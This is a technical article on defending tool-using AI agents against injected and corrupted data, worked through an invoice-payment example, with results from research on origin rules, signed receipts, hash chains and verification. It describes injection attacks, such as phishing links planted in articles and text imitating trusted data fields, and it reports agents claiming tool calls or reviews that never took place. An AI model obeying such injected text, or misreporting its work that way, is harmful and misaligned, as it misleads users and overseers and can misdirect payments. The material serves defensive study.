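The most relevant test for long tasks used attacks from AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads a malicious goal over an inbox, a calendar and files, with harmless-looking text in between. Without a defence, 71.0% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% against Qwen3-235B and 28.7% against Gemini-2.5-Flash. With ROPE, none succeeded against any model. The account number still has to come from text that the attacker wrote, however many steps the instructions are spread over.

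GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and current models may resist more of these attacks on their own. The result with ROPE is more likely to carry over to them, because the comparison doesn't depend on the model that proposed the call. That result holds for attacks that need a forbidden value in a listed argument, as the AgentLAB attacks did.

### The cost in completed tasks

Both checks stop agents from finishing some legitimate tasks. Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel. The main test of ROPE used AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks often require the agent to change its plan as it reads new information.

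| Check and benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, without and with the check | Successful attacks, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT on AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 59.8%, 46.4% | 11.1%, 0% |
| PACT on AgentDojo | Qwen-plus | 60.8%, 45.4% | 11.1%, 0% |
| ROPE on AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 46.7%, 36.7% | 49.6%, 0.3% |
| ROPE on AgentDyn | Qwen3-235B | 65.0%, 45.0% | 61.8%, 0.2% |

The rows for PACT and ROPE come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which check costs less. With GPT-4o-mini, PACT reduced the number of completed tasks from 58 to 45 out of 97, and ROPE reduced it from 28 to 22 out of 60. The evidence that PACT improves security in realistic use is thin, because the benchmark has only 27 attacks and 24 of them failed without any defence. (For Qwen-plus, the paper's text also gives 96.3% of attacks stopped, in conflict with the 100% in its table.)

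Agents also fail tasks for reasons other than the check. In runs without attacks, agents using ROPE failed 215 of 411 tasks across all models and both of its benchmarks. ROPE had refused a call in only 96 of the failed tasks, and agents also failed most of the others without ROPE.

Much of the cost depends on how well the rules fit the task. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with three fixed policies:

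- Accepting only values from the request cut completed tasks to 18.3%.
- Using the default rules without the router gave 25.0%.
- Accepting any value that appeared anywhere in the agent's environment gave 35.0%, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded.

The router recovers some of the lost tasks, but it can make mistakes. Over the 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two default rules, while the cheaper Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67, which raised the attack success rate to 5.8%. When the host ignored every change that loosened a rule, no attack succeeded with any router, but with the cheaper ones the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks. A company whose agent makes the same kind of payment every month can avoid this trade-off by writing the exact rules once by hand.

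Writing the rules need not take long. Fan and colleagues spent 75 minutes writing contracts for 15 tools, then used them for seven days. During that time, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and raised no false alarms on the other 267 calls. AGATE's content matching interfered with ordinary work more often. In six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, it refused at least one call, mainly because the agent was legitimately reusing text it had read.

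### Where origin rules fail

An origin rule accepts a false value from a permitted source, such as a mistyped account number in the supplier record or an inverted exchange rate on the approved page.

The source can also contain values that are correct but belong to someone else. A rule that accepts any account in the supplier record will let the agent pay a similarly named firm. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could steer an agent from one accepted value to another. The company can prevent this by fixing the recipient to the account listed under this supplier's identification number. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) takes a more general approach. Its method traces, during the run, the facts that led to each argument, so a value is not accepted merely because it appears somewhere in the context.

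The list may be incomplete. ROPE's default rules for payments cover the recipient but not the amount, so a payment of £10,672 instead of £7,912 would pass if it went to the right supplier. If the company added a rule for the amount, ROPE would refuse even the correct £7,912, because that figure is calculated and appears in no source. The company would need a separate program that recalculates the amount from permitted inputs.

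An omission does less damage if the host blocks arguments that have no rule, as PACT does when a specification is missing. Even then, someone has to decide whether an argument can do harm. In ROPE's tests with ordinary injection attacks, 21 of the 51 attacks that succeeded put harmful content in a message to a permitted recipient. In one case, the user had asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the article made the agent send her a phishing link too. The recipient was correct, and the message text had no origin rule. In another 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to its user, which involved no tool call for ROPE to check.

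A check can also cover the right argument but test only part of it. When an operator authorises actions in advance for particular targets, AGATE extracts the targets from the proposed call and accepts the call if one of them matches. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that every recipient is authorised. If the invoice agent e-mailed the payment details to the supplier and to a stranger, the call could pass on the supplier's address alone. ROPE would stop the call because it requires every element of a list to match. A builder should test any origin check with a list of one permitted recipient and one forbidden one.

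The check can also refuse a correct value. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE issued a refusal, ten failed mainly because it compared wording strictly, for example when the agent phrased the title of a calendar event differently from the request. The same problem could occur with an account number that has spaces in the supplier record but not in the payment call. The host can convert both versions to one format before comparing them.

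In 83 of the 96 tasks, the agent needed a value that existed only in untrusted text. One user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. The payee's account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment. It would have blocked a forged number for the same reason, so checking the origin can't distinguish a genuine number from a forged one.

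When the user leaves a sensitive value entirely to such a source, ROPE's router can lift the restriction, but then an attacker's value passes too. Seven of the successful attacks worked this way. The invoice company will face this problem with the first invoice from any new supplier, because the supplier's account number is not yet in the supplier record. Before the agent can pay, a clerk has to confirm the number with the supplier, using contact details that did not come from the invoice.

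## Recording values so that later changes show

A rule on permitted origins is of little use if the value changes after leaving its source. By the fourth day, the invoice agent's figures have passed through summaries and notes, and any of these may have altered them. To detect a change, the host has to record each value when it arrives and compare the agent's copy with that record just before the agent uses it.

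### What a tool receipt contains

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS, in which the host writes a receipt for every tool call. The host stores the receipt and passes its identifier to the model with the tool output. If the calculation tool adds up the three invoices at step 12, the receipt contains the following:

| Field | Content in the example | Purpose |
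|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this call | Exposes claims about calls that never took place |
| Tool name | Calculation tool | Shows which tool produced the value |
| Input digest | Digest of the three invoice amounts | Exposes a later change to the recorded inputs |
| Output digest | Digest of the complete output | Exposes a later change to the output |
| Result count | 1 | Exposes a wrong count, such as five e-mails instead of three |
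| Facts | Total: €9,200 | Gives the host values to compare with the agent's claims |
| Time and duration | Time of the call and how long it took | Shows how old the value is |
| Authentication code | Computed with a secret key | Exposes changes to the receipt itself |

The host computes the authentication code as

code = HMAC-SHA256(key, identifier | tool name | input digest | output digest | time).

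HMAC is a standard way of building a message authentication code from a hash function, here SHA-256. To check a receipt, the host recomputes the code from the stored fields and compares it with the original.

Basu writes that the code also protects the result count, but the printed formula omits the count, the facts and the duration. With this formula, someone who can edit stored receipts could change the total under "facts" without invalidating the code. A builder should include every field in the computation.

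The strings "9200" and "9,200.00" have different digests, so the host must convert data to one fixed format before hashing it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format with strict rules instead of JSON, a common text format for tool outputs, because JSON allows several ways of ordering fields and writing numbers.

A digest can reveal a change but can't restore the original value. The host should therefore keep the original output as well.

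### Who holds the key

The host must hold the key and keep it out of the model's context. A model with the key could produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened, and an attacker's text on a web page could cause the model to reveal the key. In NabaOS, the model receives only the receipt's identifier.

An agent that can run commands may still find the key in a file on the same machine. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing to a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools. The proxy signs a receipt for each call made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. It doesn't pass the key to the tool programs it starts. If the key is in a file and the machine also runs untrusted code, the proxy needs its own user account or container. The agent must also have no other route to the tools, such as a command line, because the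 proxy can't record calls that bypass it.

An authentication code is enough inside one company, but it can't settle a dispute between the company and its supplier, since either could have made the code with the shared key. Maxwell uses digital signatures instead. For calls between two parties, *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a receipt format that lets the caller sign the same record too. Neither party could then alter the record without invalidating the other's signature. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

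### What the tests of receipts measured

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent replies in four languages, with a planted error in 1,200 of the replies. The system compared the claims in each reply with the receipts. It detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct replies, and added 12 milliseconds per reply. The best alternative, a trained classifier, detected 68% with 10% false alarms.

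| Planted error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a name or price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The benchmark has the same number of cases of each type, so the overall rate should be the average of these six figures, which is 87.2%. Basu does not explain the difference from 91%.

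In all of these errors, the reply misreported what the tool had returned. Basu did not alter any stored values, so the 91% does not measure how often the changes that the invoice company wants to find would be detected. A digest comparison should find practically every such change, provided that the host compares the right value and the key is safe. The difficulty in Basu's test was matching free text to receipts. NabaOS relies partly on the model to label each claim with its source, and models did so in only 85% to 92% of replies.

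Maxwell's results also show that checking records is more reliable than checking prose. Epistemic Guard accepted 200 unaltered receipts and rejected all 200 altered versions. It also uses a small language model to flag replies that claim a completed action without a matching receipt. This check classified 93.2% of 250 replies correctly. In 60 further runs with live tool calls, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies (38%). Six of these false alarms involved tool names it was not set up for, and seven involved sentences reporting that an action had failed.

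For critical data, a builder should compare the arguments of the proposed call, which are already structured, and use a prose check only for the agent's final report.

### A total that changes between step 12 and step 90

Suppose the calculation tool returns €9,200 at step 12, and the host records a digest of that total. At step 47 the host summarises the context and writes the total as €9,800. At step 90 the agent multiplies the wrong total by 0.86 and proposes to pay £8,428, when the correct amount is £7,912.

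The host requires every payment call to include the total in euros and the identifier of the receipt it came from. Before paying, it does the following:

1. It finds the receipt from step 12 and checks the authentication code, which shows that the receipt is unchanged.
2. It converts the total in the proposed call to the fixed format and computes its digest.
3. It compares this digest with the one from step 12.

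| | Recorded at step 12 | Proposed at step 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Total in euros | 9200.00 | 9800.00 |
| Digest (shortened and invented for this example) | 71c4…e09b | d25f…387a |

The digests differ, so the host stops the payment, whether the summary contained a mistake or someone edited it. The same comparison would catch a router that changed the recipient's account in the payment call, because the host had already recorded the account number from the supplier record.

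If the host has a safe copy of the original total, it can compare the two figures directly. Digests are more useful when the outputs are large, or when the host stores them somewhere less secure than the receipts.

The output digest in Basu's receipt would not be enough for this comparison because it covers the complete output. If the tool returned the total together with the three invoice amounts, a digest of the total alone would not match the one in the receipt. The host needs a separate digest for each critical value.

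### Tying a value to one field and one use

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system that records each value's source, its digest, and the field it belongs in, such as the amount of a payment. Before an action, a verifier computes the digest of the value in that field and compares it with the recorded one. This also catches a genuine value in the wrong field. If the agent entered the first invoice's €4,200 as the total, the payment would fail the check even though the figure was authentic and unchanged.

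Values from web pages, tool outputs and memory also need a release before they can fill a protected field. A release is a signed permission for one value from one source to fill one field in one task. It names the tool and an expiry time, and it can limit the value to a range. In the paper's finance example, the range is 1 to 20,000 cents, but a release for 15,000 cents doesn't cover 16,000 because the two values have different digests.

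If everything matches, the verifier issues a permit for that exact action. The payment system checks the permit again just before paying and accepts it only once. If the agent repeats the request, perhaps because it lost the first confirmation, the payment system returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

Legitimate steps, such as converting euros to pounds or replacing a supplier's name with its account number, also change the value, so the old digest no longer matches. CONTINUITY accepts such a change only if a trusted service signs a statement containing the digests of both values and the name of the rule that connects them. For example, a company directory could sign a statement that a supplier's short name stands for a particular account. A faulty program that inserted an attacker's account could not produce the directory's signature.

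The prototype supports only this replacement of names with addresses or accounts. Zheng and Yang mention that currency conversion would need its own check. For the invoice payment, a trusted program would repeat the multiplication using the recorded €9,200 and the recorded rate of 0.86, then create a new record for £7,912 that refers to both earlier records.

A summary is harder to check because no formula connects it to its sources. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording the identifiers and digests of the passages behind each consolidated memory entry. This would show which passages the model worked from, but not whether it reproduced them correctly. The agent should therefore take critical data from the original sources instead of the summary.

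Zheng and Yang tested CONTINUITY on 2,560 attack cases built from 32 kinds of fault, and none led to a harmful action. The system completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred another 200, which lacked a necessary release, for further approval. A simpler setup, which checked the request at a gateway and issued a permit for the final action but did not verify what happened in between, let 65.6% of the attacks through. The complete CONTINUITY process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding network and model delays.

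For these tests, Zheng and Yang chose the faults themselves and fed them directly into their own system, without involving a language model. The results show that the program enforces its rules, but Zheng and Yang acknowledge that the tests can't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

### Chaining the records

Checking that each receipt is valid doesn't detect a missing one. If the manager withdraws the approval on the third day and someone deletes the record of the withdrawal, the payment would still go ahead because the original approval has a valid authentication code.

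Chaining exposes the deletion by including the digest of each record in the next one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of record i, hᵢ is its digest, H is the hash function, and ‖ denotes concatenation. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, which is the word "GENESIS" in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). To check the chain, a program recomputes every digest from the beginning and reports the first mismatch. If someone deletes record 57, record 58 no longer matches the record before it. Swapping two records also breaks the chain. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, reports whether it found a missing number, a wrong predecessor or an altered record.

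The last record is vulnerable because no later record contains its digest. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain exposed every change except those to the final record. They report a 90% detection rate, which only reflects their choice of ten positions. Someone can also remove several records from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that the remaining records still form a valid chain, so the result looks like a shorter log.

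A plain chain also fails if an intruder can rewrite the whole log and recompute every digest. The intruder can't recompute the digests if they depend on a secret key that the intruder doesn't have. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* tested a chain with such a key against 500 changes of five kinds and detected all of them. But the deletions removed a record from the middle of the log, so the test didn't cover records missing from the end.

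To detect records missing from the end of the chain, the host has to store the latest digest and the record count somewhere the intruder can't change. This applies even to a chain with a secret key, such as the one in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026). The interval between these copies determines how much recent history could disappear unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which covers robots controlled by language models, suggests making a copy after every privileged action if the risk is high. The invoice company could make one before every payment.

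Bindschaedler and colleagues consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for a company's own audits. Their system also publishes digests on a public blockchain, for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. It groups records into batches of 100 and combines each batch's digests in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. Publishing only the final digest of each batch would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost blockchain. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, so the chain adds too little delay to justify leaving it out.

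A chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, because the numbering continues without a gap. An intruder who controls the host can also add false records that fit the chain. The copies stored elsewhere protect only the records made before the break-in.

### A signed false value is still false

Suppose the approved exchange-rate page gives 1.16 instead of 0.86 at step 30. The host records the rate, signs the receipt and adds it to the chain. At step 90 the digest matches, the signature is valid and the chain is unbroken. The trusted program repeats the multiplication correctly, and the company pays £10,672 instead of £7,912.

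A receipt reveals only changes made after the host records a value. Maxwell notes that a tool server that falsely reports success will still get a validly signed receipt. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims rated "fully verified" were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool output was wrong. That percentage depends on how often the simulated tools made mistakes, so it can't predict the accuracy of an agent with less reliable tools.

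CONTINUITY has the same limit. Zheng and Yang write that "integrity is not semantic correctness". If a trusted program misreads an invoice and signs a release for the wrong amount, the system will enforce that amount.

The wording of a check's result matters. Basu warns that a "fully verified" label can create a false sense of security. A message such as "unchanged since step 30" shows the manager what the host has established without implying that the rate is right.

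### Why labels must stay outside the model's text

An attacker who can write part of the context can imitate a label put there to record the result of one of these checks, such as one marking an account number as coming from the supplier record.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study attacks of this kind, in which the attacker's text imitates data that the agent trusts, such as the sender of a message or the result of an earlier tool call. Like a false account number, the text does not have to contain a command to work. A language model infers where one field ends and the next begins, rather than following fixed rules as an ordinary program does, and can accept even an imperfect imitation.

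Across six models from late 2025, 31.3% to 43.3% of these attacks succeeded when the data was in JSON format, and 33.3% to 100% succeeded when it described web page elements. Choi and colleagues also tested a complete agent using GPT-5.2, where 49.1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of attacks that injected commands. A filter trained to recognise injected commands detected none of the 108 data attacks. Newer models may resist more data attacks.

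In one attack, a coding agent accepted an imitation of an earlier tool result and concluded that it had already reviewed a software change. Asking the user to confirm did not reliably help, because the agent's explanation repeated the mistake. A host that keeps receipts could detect the deception because it would have none for the supposed review. The host has to do the lookup itself, because the model can't tell a genuine identifier from an invented one.

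Choi and colleagues tested several defences on the agent. Adding unpredictable characters to field names lowered the attack success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of legitimate tasks, down from 86.5%. Only the strict version of CaMeL, a system that tracks the origins of values outside the model's text, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed 36.5% of legitimate tasks. The normal version let 23.1% of attacks through, which the researchers attribute to a bug that dropped the origin labels when a model extracted values from tool outputs.

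The host should keep origin labels and digests in its own records, attach them to every value derived from a recorded one, and compare them in those records when the agent proposes an action. Labels in the context can inform the model, but no payment should depend on them. If an e-mail imitates an entry from the supplier record, the model may treat it as genuine, but the host's records will show that the lookup tool never returned the account number in the e-mail.

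## Checking whether a returned value is true

An exchange rate of 1.16 that comes from the approved page and stays unchanged for four days passes every check described so far, but the company overpays by £2,760. To find out whether a value is true, the host has to compare it with other evidence. The host can test whether the value lies in a normal range, recompute it, reread the source or have a second model examine it.

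| Check | False value it can catch | False value it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range test | A rate of 1.16 when rates normally lie between 0.80 and 0.92 | A rate of 0.88, or another supplier's account number |
| Recomputation | A total of €9,800 for the three invoices | A mistyped invoice amount |
| Rereading the source | An account number that the lookup tool returned wrongly once | An account number that is wrong in the supplier record |
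| Second model | An approval summarised without its condition, if the model also sees the manager's message | Anything false in the evidence that both models read |

### Range tests

A range test flags a number that lies outside fixed limits or too far from a reference value. It takes almost no computation and needs no model, but it only catches errors larger than the margin it allows.

Wu and colleagues tried such a test on the reversed risk scores that their financial agents had accepted. The test compared each returned score with a reference score and flagged the score if the two differed by more than one point. The reversal moved scores of 1 and 5 by four points and scores of 2 and 4 by two, so the test detected it every time. When the manipulation shifted scores by at most one point, the test detected nothing.

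The damage done by the small shifts is less clear. Wu and colleagues measured how far an agent's recommendations departed from those it gave with correct data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full manipulation produced a difference of 0.384 and the small shifts 0.233. However, for models accessed through a provider, recommendations also differed by 0.174 to 0.230 between two runs with correct data, so much of the 0.233 may be ordinary variation. Misleading headlines with no false numbers produced a difference of 0.176, and a range test can't examine headlines.

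In the invoice example, limits of 0.80 and 0.92 would catch the inverted rate, but a false rate of 0.88 would pass and cost the company £184. Narrower limits would catch both errors but raise false alarms when the real rate moved outside them. The company can set the limits according to how large an overpayment it is willing to risk.

A range test, however tight, misses a correct amount attached to the wrong thing. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) describes an agent that has to find the store with the highest revenue. The table shows $450,000 for Store B, but the tool returns $450,000 for Store A. To catch this error, the host needs evidence that connects the amount to the store, just as it needs evidence that connects an account number to a supplier.

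### Recomputation

If a value was calculated, the host can check it by repeating the calculation from the recorded inputs, and it should do this with program code rather than a language model. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026), a study of an assistant that answers questions about companies' finances, tested Python and several language models on 100 financial calculations. Python solved all 100, Ministral 3 8B solved 72 and Mistral-7B solved 29. GPT-5 was given only the first 50 and solved 49. The wrong answers often looked reasonable. For example, Mistral-7B calculated a 6.83% rise in revenue when revenue had fallen by 9.44%.

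Repeating the arithmetic doesn't show that the calculation was the right one. For example, a growth rate can be computed correctly from two revenue figures but labeled with the wrong years. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a verifier that can run code and trace claims to their sources, and has a library of short texts about typical mistakes. One of these texts is an instruction to check whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. Developers can write similar checks for calculations an agent performs regularly, such as a check that an exchange rate converts euros to pounds and not pounds to euros.

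The inputs can also describe the wrong subject. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their assistant how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, it reported revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6%, using figures from a sample file about AMD, another chip company. Python had computed every number, and the assistant's validator approved the answer at the first attempt. The assistant made the same mistake with a question about Alphabet. The validator confirmed that each cited passage existed and that each number matched a computed result, but it never compared the company in the data with the company in the question. Rajpurohit and colleagues propose adding that comparison, which takes as little computation as a range test. For the invoice agent, the host would check that the supplier's identification number matches in every record it uses.

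### Rereading the source: how ToxicBench works

A tool can return a false value even though its source is correct. Tao and Yin built a benchmark for this case, called ToxicBench. The agent answers questions about small tables using tools such as Python or SQL, a language for querying databases. A proxy between the agent and the tool runs the tool normally and then edits the output:

õ = P(f, x, o; θ)

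Here f is the tool, x is its input, o = f(x) is the true output, θ is the chosen corruption, and õ is the output the agent receives. The source tables never change, so an agent can still get the correct answer by checking again. Each task also runs once without the proxy's edits, for comparison.

Some of the corruptions change numbers. The proxy may multiply a total or an average by some factor, reverse a sign, invert a ratio, use the wrong denominator, ignore a filter, or change the unit. Other corruptions change what the data means. The proxy may attach a figure to the wrong entity, swap the treatment and control groups of an experiment, swap the meanings of two columns, supply an outdated description of the data, or return passages that favour a wrong conclusion.

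Tao and Yin measure success over all runs. Their other measures cover only the runs in which the agent actually received an altered output:

- Anomaly detection means that the final answer names a specific conflict or implausible value. General caution doesn't count.
- Validation means that, after the altered output, the agent obtains new relevant evidence, for example by rereading the rows. The new evidence may itself be false.
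- Adoption means that the final answer contains the false value.
- Blind compliance is adoption without detection or validation.
- Validated adoption is adoption despite validation.
- Recovery is a correct answer after detection or validation.

The separate measures matter because a wrong answer can have different causes, each needing a different remedy. The agent may never have checked the value, may have checked it against other false data, or may have found the correct value and still chosen the false one.

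The main test used 118 tasks and a GPT model in three common agent frameworks.

| Framework | Success with correct outputs | Success with altered outputs | Fall in points | Blind compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 | 27% |

In a wider comparison of nine combinations of model and framework, agents obtained new evidence to check the corrupted item in 67% of runs with an outdated data description, but in only 21% of runs with a swapped label. A swapped label looks normal, so an agent has little reason to check it.

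### A plain second attempt against a request to verify

Tao and Yin then ran the agent a second time on each task and always used the second answer. They tried three versions of this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. In all three, the second run had the same tables and tools as the first.

| Method | What the second run receives | Success with altered outputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
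| One attempt | No second run | 0.89 | 16.91 s |
| Plain second attempt | Only the question | 1.00 | 35.89 s |
| Verification prompt | The first answer, marked as untrusted, and a request to check it against the data | 0.90 | 33.62 s |
| General checklist | The same, with a list of things to check in both runs | 0.97 | 39.79 s |

The checklist included units, denominators, filters, column meanings and whether each value belonged to the right entity, but the plain second attempt did at least as well as either form of explicit verification.

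This is probably because the proxy altered only the first suitable output. Every later tool call returned correct data, whether or not anyone had asked the agent to verify. The second attempt may have succeeded only because the fault was gone, as when someone repeats a lookup after a temporary error. The result is therefore weak evidence about faults that persist.

The verification prompt's low score is also uncertain. A program graded the answers, and Tao and Yin had two people regrade a sample. On 20 tasks with altered outputs, the program accepted 80% of the verification prompt's answers, while the two people accepted all of them. In the same sample, a plain second attempt still beat a single attempt, 100% to 80%. Builders can therefore rely more on the gain from trying again than on the ranking of the three methods.

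All three methods roughly doubled the time per task. That delay is acceptable before a payment, but it adds up if the host has to recheck each of the hundreds of values an agent might handle.

### When the second reading is false too

Tao and Yin separated the effect of the evidence from that of the instruction in a controlled test. They wrote 24 questions about three public data sets, the largest with 17,379 rows of bicycle rentals. The tool returned each result in three forms, a number and two text versions of it. The agent still answered 20 questions correctly when the proxy changed only the number, but none when it changed all three forms.

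The second stage started from those 24 failed runs. In half of the new runs, the agent began again with only the question, and in the other half it reviewed the complete record of the failed run. Each new run received a fresh tool result, either correct or false, and Tao and Yin repeated every combination twice.

| Second stage | Correct answers with a correct fresh result | Correct answers with a false fresh result |
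|---|---|---|
| New attempt | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Review of the failed run | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Only one review with a correct result failed, because it ran out of steps while paging through raw data. Both methods worked whenever the fresh result was correct and failed whenever it was false.

The proxy altered only the requested calculation, so the agents that received false results could still have read the raw rows or worked out an average from a sum and a count. None of them did so successfully. A builder who wants the answer worked out a second way should therefore have the host do it rather than rely on the agent.

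In a further test, the proxy altered each suitable output with a probability between 25% and 100%, so rechecks could also return false data. Altered outputs reached the agent in 1,054 of the 1,572 runs. In 101 of those 1,054 runs, the agent rechecked the value but still adopted the false one. In 78 of these 101 runs, all the relevant rechecks returned altered data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered recheck, but Tao and Yin's program could match it to the correct answer in only one run. A recheck therefore doesn't guarantee recovery, but the test doesn't establish that the agent ignored sufficient correct evidence in all 101 runs.

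ToxicBench tests a narrow setting. Most of its tables are synthetic and have between 3 and 12 rows, so an agent can reread the whole table in one call. A company's database may have millions of rows. The agent's rechecks also always return to the same source files, so the benchmark doesn't test comparison with an independent source.

### The arithmetic of shared evidence

Suppose each reading of a value has a 25% chance of being false, and the host reads it three times. If the readings fail independently, the chance that all three are false is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. If all three come from one source that has a 25% chance of being corrupted, the chance is still 25%, because a corrupted source makes every reading false.

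Real cases often lie in between. Let s be the probability that the shared source is false, and p the probability that a reading goes wrong when the source is correct. If those reading errors are independent, the chance that all n readings are false is

s + (1 − s)pⁿ.

Suppose a source has a 5% chance of being false (s), and each reading of a true source independently has a 25% chance of being false (p). One reading is then false 28.8% of the time, and three readings are all false 6.5% of the time. Ten readings reduce this to about 5.0%, but more readings can't bring it below 5% because they all share the same source. Adding a second, independent source can reduce the risk further. If it also has a 5% chance of being false, both sources are false only 0.25% of the time.

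Two websites that copy their rates from the same provider count as one source here. So do two tools that read the same database, although the second tool protects against a fault in the first.

A host may have a correct reading without knowing which one it is. With three independent readings, each with a p = 25% chance of being false, at least one is correct 98.4% of the time, but 56.3% of the time the host has a mixture of correct and false readings. It could take a majority vote. If the false readings all give the same number, as they would if an attacker had chosen it, the vote selects the correct value 84.4% of the time, which is better than the 75% from a single reading but well below 98.4%.

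When two readings give different account numbers for a supplier, the host needs a reason to prefer one, such as evidence that it came directly from the supplier record and the other from a cached copy. Until the host has such a reason, the conflict justifies holding the payment, but not sending the money to either account.

### Repeated answers from one false passage

A common way to estimate whether a model's answer is reliable is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested this method, called self-consistency, with questions about company reports. For each question, they made a false version of the passage containing the answer by multiplying the key figure by 0.73, 0.82, 1.18 or 1.27 and changing nothing else. The model answered five times from the correct version and five times from the false one.

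One study compared self-consistency with two checks. The first, a shared-evidence check, looked for the answer's figure in the passage the model had read. The second looked for it in the original passage.

| | Mistral-7B, 60 questions | DeepSeek-R1-8B, 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five answers, correct passage | 55% | 26% |
| Agreement among five answers, false passage | 59% | 20% |
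| Accuracy of the most common answer, correct passage | 50% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer, false passage | 0% | 3% |
| Answers from the false passage flagged by the shared-evidence check | 35% | 68% |
| Answers from the false passage flagged by comparison with the original | 77% | 90% |

Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but its answers agreed with each other slightly more than before. An operator who used agreement as a measure of confidence would have missed the drop. DeepSeek-R1-8B, which reasons before it answers, didn't recover the true figures either.

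The shared-evidence check is less useful than this table suggests. It accepts any figure that appears in the passage, so it accepts the false figure whenever the model copies it correctly. The answers it flagged must have contained some other figure that was not in the passage, which means it caught the model's reading mistakes but none of the planted errors that the model copied.

Comparing an answer with the original passage can miss errors too. The 23% of Mistral-7B's answers that passed this check were also wrong, so they must have contained the wrong figure from the same passage, as in the wrong-store problem. A stricter check would test whether the figure appears in the right row and column.

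The 77% and 90% are upper limits for this kind of check, because the experiment supplied an original that was certain to be correct, which a working agent may not have. The test was also small, both models are old and weak by current standards, and half of Mistral-7B's answers were wrong even with the correct passage. A stronger model would give different percentages, but a false figure that was copied correctly will always match its source passage, however capable the model is.

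### Tool wording that misleads agent and verifier

A tool's output can mislead even when it contains no false numbers. Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents in *Who Verifies the Tools?*. One of the assistant's search tools returns at most 20 documents. The archive has 4,772 documents for 1920, but the tool's output for that year began with "Found 20 document(s)". The search had worked, and all 20 entries were correct. An agent that then reports that the archive has 20 documents for 1920 is wrong, but a verifier that compares this answer with the tool output will approve it.

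Jeffries examined four kinds of omission from the same system. For each kind, Jeffries tested two wordings of the same tool result, one that left out the important fact and one that stated it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 32 questions five times with each wording.

| Fact left out | Example | Answers with an unsupported claim, old wording | Same, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
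| How much the tool searched | It searched the first million characters and described this as the full text | 100% | 8% |
| How many results it left out | It listed 20 of 4,772 documents | 62% | 0% |
| That a value is an estimate | It calculated a page number from the position in the text | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belongs to | It gave a document number that the agent used as a scan number | 100% | 94% |

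Jeffries measured the effect on verifiers by writing a false answer for each case and showing it to three models with each wording. For the first three kinds of omission, the verifiers accepted the false answer all 90 times with the old wording and rejected it all 90 times with the new one. For identifiers, they accepted it 18 times out of 30 with the old wording and 14 out of 30 with the new.

The verifiers were asked whether the tool output supported the answer, and they may have judged that correctly. Jeffries therefore took 46 false answers that agents had written and varied both the question and the evidence. Each cell shows how many of 92 verdicts accepted a false answer.

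| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

A builder has to supply the relevant facts and also ask whether the value is correct, rather than whether it is supported. Asking about correctness without the facts didn't help, and supplying the facts while still asking about support helped only partly.

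These rates don't show how common such omissions are, since Jeffries chose cases where the old wording was known to be defective. The agents also had to answer from one tool output, whereas in practice they could have searched again. And the new wording included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the stated facts may not account for the whole improvement.

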